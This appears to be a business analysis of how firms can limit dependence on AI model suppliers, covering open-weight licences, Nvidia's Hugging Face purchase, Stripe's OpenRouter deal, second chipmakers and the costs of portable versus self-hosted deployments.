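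Keeping a usable copy of a model takes more than saving the weights. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a note by the Italian software company noze, points out that the recommended settings and running instructions are often in a separate file on the download page. For GLM-5.3, that page explains how to run the model on Huawei's Ascend processors, which a firm would need to know to avoid Nvidia. The company advises keeping a local copy of any model that a service depends on, recording its exact version and checking that the files are intact.

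A firm's own copy of a model falls further behind newer models every month, and its replacement may not fit on the same machine. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. A server with eight B200s has about 1,488 GB of memory, which would leave almost no room to process requests. A firm that bought such a server for GLM-5.2 would need a second one to run Kimi K3 properly, while a firm using a hosting company would only have to change the model name.

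### Do makers keep publishing their best models?

Firms that rely on Meta's open models get a good but older model, because Meta now sells access to its best ones instead of publishing them. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open the weights. On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) identifies as the earlier version 1.2. A few days earlier, Meta had introduced its stronger Muse Wonder models, which are closed.

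The leading Chinese laboratories have been more generous. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and of the stronger K3.1 Pro in November, and DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish their leading models. Moonshot has a practical reason to publish, because other companies can then run its models on their own processors. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot would have less reason to publish if it could buy enough processors to serve everyone itself.

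Model makers are also adding conditions to their licences. The table draws on 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* for Kimi K3, noze's description for GLM-5.3, and Lambert's (2026) *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* for Meta's licence.

| Model | Main licence condition |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Standard MIT licence, with no revenue limit |
| GLM-5.3 | Close to MIT, with an added clause that has a $10 billion threshold |
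| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence; products must display "Built with Muse" |

Most of these conditions would not stop a firm from using a model internally. Lambert notes that Meta's licence permits internal research and applications. But the licence also covers the model's outputs, so a firm that wants to train its own smaller model on them faces legal uncertainty. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but that offers little reassurance to a large company with a legal department.

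The conditions affect hosts more. Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, and has signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. A host that needs $1 to cover its costs would have to charge $1.43 if it gave up 30% of its revenue. 华尔街见闻 found that Together AI and Modal charge about the same for K3 as Moonshot does ($3 for input and $15 for output), and that DigitalOcean charges slightly less. It found no evidence that Moonshot sets a common price. Still, K3's hosts compete less on price than GLM-5.2's hosts do. DeepInfra's list price for GLM-5.2 is little more than half of Zhipu's.

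Revenue sharing could also keep developers releasing open models for longer, since it lets them earn money from the models they publish. For a self-hosting firm, a new model with a licence that charges hosts is better than no new model.

Politics could end the releases more abruptly. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). Beijing is considering export restrictions that could cover open weights. If one Chinese maker stopped publishing, a firm could move to another maker's models, but most of the alternatives are also Chinese. Lambert estimates that until October more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. A single decision in Beijing could therefore remove most of a firm's best options for its next model. Such a decision would do less harm now than in the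 summer, because firms could also turn to Meta's release or Amazon's Ergo, now the leading American open model.

### Who owns the download site and the marketplace?

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and its download software connects to Hugging Face's site unless the user sets another address.

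Nvidia's chief executive promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that Hugging Face will support models from every maker and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. DW reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC the aim was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia. But Hugging Face's founders had seen Nvidia's money as a threat to that independence. Nusca reports that in 2025 they turned down a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder.

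Nvidia has a reason to keep open models cheap and plentiful. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. If models and cloud services became cheaper, more firms would use AI and more of the money spent on it would go to chips. A self-hosting firm would benefit from cheaper models but would still have to buy processors from Nvidia, which wants to charge as much as it can for them.

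The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia is also discussing a takeover of Reflection AI, or a larger investment in it, so it could end up supplying the chips and owning both the download site and one of the leading American makers of open models. Nvidia gave up an earlier deal, its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. noze cautions that the cases differ, because Nvidia's competitors build their chips on Arm's designs, whereas Hugging Face distributes models.

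Firms can watch for signs that Nvidia is breaking its promises. noze suggests checking whether the download software still works with other sites, whether its interface stays the same, and whether model pages still carry instructions for rival chips. Subtler favouritism, such as showing Nvidia's own models first in search results, would be harder to prove. Nvidia would also see which models are becoming popular weeks before the mainstream technology press reports on them, according to Naveen Chhabra, an analyst quoted by Axios.

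A biased download site would do limited harm to a firm that already has its models, and the firm could get some new ones elsewhere. For example, Meta's model is available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But getting it from one of those three would mean going back to the big cloud companies.

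Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter matters more to firms that buy hosted models. The reported price was between $7 billion and $8 billion, months after investors had valued OpenRouter at a reported $1.3 billion (Fortune, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, 2026). OpenRouter (2026) promises to treat all models equally and claims this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company."

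Stripe processes payments and does not sell chips or leading models, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour particular suppliers. It could still raise OpenRouter's 5.5% fee or send more traffic to hosts that pay Stripe. Customers could respond by opening accounts directly with hosts. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, expects routing to become a commodity. If it does, no single marketplace would have much power over its customers.

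### Using a second chipmaker

AT&T limits its dependence on Nvidia by also running work on AMD's processors. Its chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, says in Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026) that the company wants to avoid "being tied to a specific chipset", model or set of development tools. Fierce Network argues that suppliers can't dictate prices to a customer that has shown its work runs on several kinds of chip. That is plausible, but the article gives no example of a discount AT&T obtained this way.

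AT&T's best-documented use of AMD chips also shows how one dependence can replace another. AMD (2026) reports that AT&T trained OTel 2.0 on AMD processors but selected the training data through Microsoft's cloud service. AT&T therefore relied less on Nvidia but still needed one of the three largest cloud companies.

One of the main costs of adding a second chipmaker is that engineers have to test each model on both kinds of chip, because the software and speed differ. If each test took an engineer one week, testing DeepSeek's five releases between April and October on a second chip would have cost about $17,800.

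The other cost of using two chipmakers is idle hardware. AT&T has enough open-model work for about 40 machines, so splitting it between two kinds of chip would require at most one extra machine, or 2.5% more hardware. A firm with enough work for only one machine would have to buy two, doubling its hardware bill. Most firms would therefore pay proportionally much more than AT&T to avoid relying on a single chipmaker.

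Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers are another alternative to Nvidia for small teams. Meta's new model, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two of them with a combined 1,024 GB of memory. For each token, the computers must read the 42 billion parameters that the model uses, or 42 GB at 8 bits each. Each computer can read 1,200 GB a second, so together they could generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, which is fast enough for one developer but not for an office.

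### How exposed is a firm under each option?

The table shows how exposed a firm is to each of the five parts of dependence. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they apply only if an open model can do the firm's work. If only one closed model can do it, the firm depends heavily on that model's maker and none of the other options will help.

| Way to buy | Price rises | Lost access or forced changes | Data exposure | Reliance on one supplier's capability | Cost of switching |
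|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hosted open model by API | Low to medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Open model on rented processors | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Open model on owned hardware | Low until replacement | Low | Low | High | High |
| Several hosts and models by API | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

**Price rises.** The maker of a closed model sets its price everywhere, whereas hosts of an open model compete on price, though less so when the licence makes them share revenue. Rented processors are rated high for this risk because rents can rise quickly and rival clouds need the same chips. A firm that owns its processors is protected until it has to replace them.

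**Lost access or forced changes.** If a host drops an open model, customers can look for another host, which they can't do if a developer retires a closed model. A firm running its own copy of an open model avoids both problems, but it needs a spare machine or a backup host so that one broken server doesn't stop the service.

All the options that charge by the token get a high rating for data exposure, because even a host with strict terms handles the prompts. On rented processors, the firm controls the software, but the data is in another company's building.

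Owned hardware gets the worst rating for reliance on one supplier's capability because the next good model may be too large to run on it, as Kimi K3 would be for many servers. Customers who pay by the token can use a new model as soon as its maker or a host offers it.

Buyers of hosted open models get the best rating for switching costs because they can change hosts without changing models. A firm that owns hardware gets the worst because it has money tied up in machines that may not suit its next choice.

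### Keeping software portable

The last row of the table describes a firm that uses hosted models but can change both host and model quickly. It writes its software for a common API format, keeps a set of tests based on its own work, and regularly runs those tests on a second model. It can also store a copy of its current model's weights without running the model itself. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up 465 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. If every host dropped the model, the firm could rent processors and run its stored copy.

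Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a month on GLM-5.2 at Zhipu's price, which buys about 4.7 billion tokens. The table compares the yearly cost of staying with one host, keeping the software portable, and running the model on an owned server with eight B200s. The tests take an engineer one week each quarter. In the practice runs, the firm checks that its stored copy works by renting four B200s at November's implied price for a day each quarter.

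| Yearly cost | One host | Portable | Owned server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or server and half-time engineer | $120,000 | $120,000 | $256,000 |
| OpenRouter's 5.5% fee | none | $6,600 | none |
| Tests on a second model | none | $14,200 | none |
| Practice runs | none | $3,700 | none |
| Total | $120,000 | $144,500 | $256,000 |

Portability adds about $24,500 a year to this firm's costs, while owning a server adds $136,000. A spare server would add another $163,000. The firm would have to spend about $226,000 a year on tokens before the single server became cheaper than the portable option.

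Portability has weaknesses that the server does not share. Every extra host is another company that may see the firm's documents, so the firm has to limit where confidential requests can go. A shortage of processors could also raise all hosts' prices at once, so switching hosts would not help. Paying extra for the server makes most sense for work that no outside company may see, or that has to continue without an internet connection.
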